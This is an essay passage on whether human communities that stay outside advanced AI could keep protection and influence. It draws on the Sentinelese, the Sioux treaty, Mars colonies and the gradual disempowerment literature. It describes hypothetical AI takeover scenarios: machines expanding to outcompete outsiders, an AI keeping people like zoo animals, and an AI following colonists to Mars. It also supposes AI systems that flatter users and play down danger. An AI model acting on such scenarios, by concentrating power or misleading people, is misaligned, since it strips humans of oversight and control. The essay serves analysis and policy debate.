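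The Sentinelese, an estimated few dozen to few hundred people living on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, have never agreed to laws shared with outsiders. They drive off most visitors with bows and arrows, but India's navy could land at any time. They remain isolated because India forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of the island and patrols the surrounding sea. In 2018 John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him. In 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed briefly. Either man could have brought a disease to which the islanders had no resistance.

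India pays for the patrols around North Sentinel and gets no taxes, work or votes from the islanders in return. It could end the patrols, and the islanders might not find out until boats arrived. Nobody has yet had a use for North Sentinel like a highway or port, and India has been less careful elsewhere in the same territory. A highway still runs through the reserve of the Jarawa people, although the Supreme Court ordered the government in 2002 to close that stretch. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a town on Great Nicobar, where the Shompen live largely apart from other people.

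The Amish and the Sentinelese do without most modern technology, but neither escapes its effects. The climate around North Sentinel Island is changing because of fuel burned elsewhere. The Amish have some influence over what happens to them because, as citizens, they can vote, and their neighbours will argue for them. The Sentinelese have no influence beyond driving off people who come within range of their arrows.

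### Reserves in the futurists' accounts

In Vinge's kindest future, the unaltered people, whom he called "stay-behinds", would depend on superhuman minds for their good treatment. Even if they appeared to be in charge, they would have no real control, and keeping up the appearance would take those minds little effort.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil imagined that by 2099 biological people would be a small minority, whom he called "mostly original substrate humans". Machines would protect them out of respect for the species that built the first machines. But people without neural implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who had them.

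Tegmark's *Life 3.0* includes a darker version called "Zookeeper", in which an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive like zoo animals, and they are miserable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) describes another of his futures, "Reversion", as preventing superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological society like that of the Amish. The comparison is misleading because the real Amish buy steel and medicine from the industrial society around them. Reversion is relinquishment on a global scale, and it works only if everyone takes part, since a single country that kept its factories could conquer the rest or build the superintelligence itself.

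Hanson would rather people relied on law than on the machines' kindness. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has no skills to sell, so she cares less about her neighbours' opinions than about low prices and protection from thieves. He argues that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people's savings could buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in that society. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that enforcing contracts between generations would be easier and safer than proving that every future AI will keep benign values.

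| Imagined future | Who would pay? | Who could end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's stay-behinds | The superhuman minds | The superhuman minds |
| Kurzweil's mostly original humans | Machines and people who live as software | The same majority |
| Tegmark's Zookeeper | The AI | The AI |
| Tegmark's Reversion | Everyone, by losing modern medicine and machinery | Anyone who rebuilt an industry |
| Hanson's retirees | The retirees, from their savings | Whoever enforces the law |

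Only Hanson's version gives people outside the change a right they can claim while a greater intelligence exists. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* objected that the law would also have to stop anyone from centralising power, and a commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* objected that property is only a social convention.

American history supports both objections. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved a large territory, including the Black Hills of South Dakota, for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874, and Congress took them in 1877. Throughout those years American settlers had strong property rights against one another. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest, to the Sioux, who have refused the money because they want the land. A powerful group can therefore keep the peace among its own members under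 one law and treat outsiders under another. Hanson's argument depends on the machines using the same law for both, and he doesn't show why they would have to.

### What an outsider would see

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers what members of a community would see if they stayed outside an intelligence explosion and the machines left them alone. He thinks the answer depends on whether the explosion goes inward or outward.

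In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Outsiders could at first record what went on inside and replay it slowly. If the minds inside ran a million times faster than human minds, one second of activity would take more than eleven days to replay, so the viewers would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment couldn't record the details, and they could measure only overall properties, such as temperature. Hutter compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

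He suspects that outsiders would no longer recognise the intelligence they were looking at. A society that wanted to save memory would compress its data by removing every repetition and pattern, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. The argument applies only to data the insiders keep for themselves, because they could still send outsiders messages at a speed they could follow. But the insiders would choose what to send, and outsiders would have no independent way to check it.

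In an outward explosion, the machines convert more and more matter into computers that are no better than existing ones. Outsiders then have to compete for resources with minds more capable than theirs. Hutter thinks outsiders could probably only flee, and that even fleeing would fail once the machines spread fast enough, since in principle only the speed of light limits their expansion.

A community could live peacefully beside an inward explosion, in which computers get better without becoming more numerous, so it matters which kind occurs. Hutter notes that computing now grows through both better computers and more of them. He expects the inward growth to stop when computers are as good as physics allows. Any further increase in computing power would then require taking more matter.

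### Escape by distance

Elon Musk once told Demis Hassabis that people needed a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, according to a 2017 article by Maureen Dowd in *Vanity Fair*. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

He is probably right. People would need six to nine months to reach Mars, and a good opportunity to leave comes only about every 26 months. A machine could make the same trip without air or food, and software could be sent by radio. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter can send data to Earth at up to 6 million bits a second. A link to Mars at that speed would deliver a one-terabyte AI model in about fifteen days. The colonists could refuse to run it, but all of them would have to keep refusing.

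Space colonists would be less able than almost anyone on Earth to live without advanced technology. An Amish farmer whose generator fails still has air, rain and soil, but colonists would need machines even to breathe. With so few workers, they would also want as much automation as they could get.

Colonists would also have to import computer chips, medicines and spare parts for decades. Musk's test of a self-sufficient colony is whether it would survive if the supply ships stopped coming, and he has estimated that this would take about a million people. Until then, people on Earth would pay for the colony, and whoever controlled the ships could end it. Distance would still help protect colonists from a disaster confined to Earth, such as an engineered plague, but not from a machine whose goals led it there.

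### Protection that depends on being needed

Communities on Earth rely on the society around them, so they are in trouble if that society stops looking after ordinary people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by machines.

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more, though less visibly, that institutions can't run without people. Labour income is about 60 percent of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. The need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers has made rulers bargain with their subjects and has encouraged rulers to educate people and extend political rights.

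If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes on AI companies and police its citizens with machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," co-author David Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

Oil states are better evidence for this argument's claim about political influence than for its claim about comfort. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax and receive free health care, but the ruling family holds most of the power. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates comfort from influence, warning that people could stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any practical way to challenge decisions or change the goals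 that AI systems serve.

The Sentinelese are a harder case for the theory, because India protects them without needing them for anything. People can evidently protect a group out of conscience rather than need, at least when doing so requires little of them and they hold the power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose a community that avoids AI owns 1 percent of the world's wealth. If its wealth grows by 5 percent a year and everyone else's by 20 percent, then after thirty years it is more than four times as rich but owns less than 0.02 percent of the total. If land prices have risen as fast as everyone else's wealth, the community can buy less than 2 percent as much land as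 before. It could also legally lose the farms it already owns if it can't pay its property taxes. If its income has grown only as fast as its own wealth, a property tax that rises with land prices and was equal to 5 percent of its income at the start would now be nearly three times its income.

Living without AI could become harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may one day need AI's help to take part in important areas of culture, as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. They point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

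### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that wages might disappear. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that people would still own the companies, so income would go to them instead of to workers. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few capital owners, executives and officials. They could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

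Davidson may be right that some people would keep their power, but they would be unlikely to include members of a community that had stayed outside. Their position looks worse in the scenario he offers to strengthen the paper's case. In it, most people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. The people who see the problem use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

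Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in these scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects highly skilled workers who lose their jobs to organise better than the textile workers did. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, because their institutions differ so much. The biggest upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", might come before any superintelligence, as a result of people expecting one.

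If the change spreads unevenly, people who want to stay outside it could move to a country where it is slower. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that give up the economic benefits of AI could end up weaker than those where people have lost the most influence. Jedlička's examples of resistance partly support the theory he criticises. The writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed them. The British government used thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers, but a government with enough machines wouldn't have to recruit soldiers.

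### Shares, votes and rights

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

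One way to replace wages is to give everyone a share of the income that machines produce. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this kind of dependence gives the state economic power over the people it supports. Shares that people held in their own names would be harder to cut, though their owners would still need a court to enforce their claim. Someone who lived on dividends might not survive losing her shares, because she would have no wages to fall back on.

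*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic. It recommends taxing AI and directing the proceeds mainly to people who lose their jobs to it, and says that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This addresses the problem only if votes still influence governments that no longer depend on voters for anything else, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also propose giving AI systems rights. They argue that people and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could make many small trades, and an attacker would lose the benefit of future ones. *The case for AI property rights* adds that AI systems that owned property would hesitate to take people's, for fear of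 losing their own. But the settlers who wanted the Black Hills also owned property, and that fear didn't stop them from taking the land. A reply to *Give AIs a stake in the future* warns that a culture produced largely by AI might persuade people to give up control voluntarily, in which case property law would protect the transfer.

A legal right to live unaugmented would help outsiders more directly. In 2023, 94 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. That right helps someone without a smartphone only if public offices keep staffed counters. A right to live unaugmented would likewise require schools that taught at an unaugmented pace and officials who could explain decisions in terms unaugmented people understood. Everyone else would pay for these services. Most of Geneva's voters can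 imagine needing a staffed counter one day, but an augmented majority would have less reason to fund services for unaugmented people.
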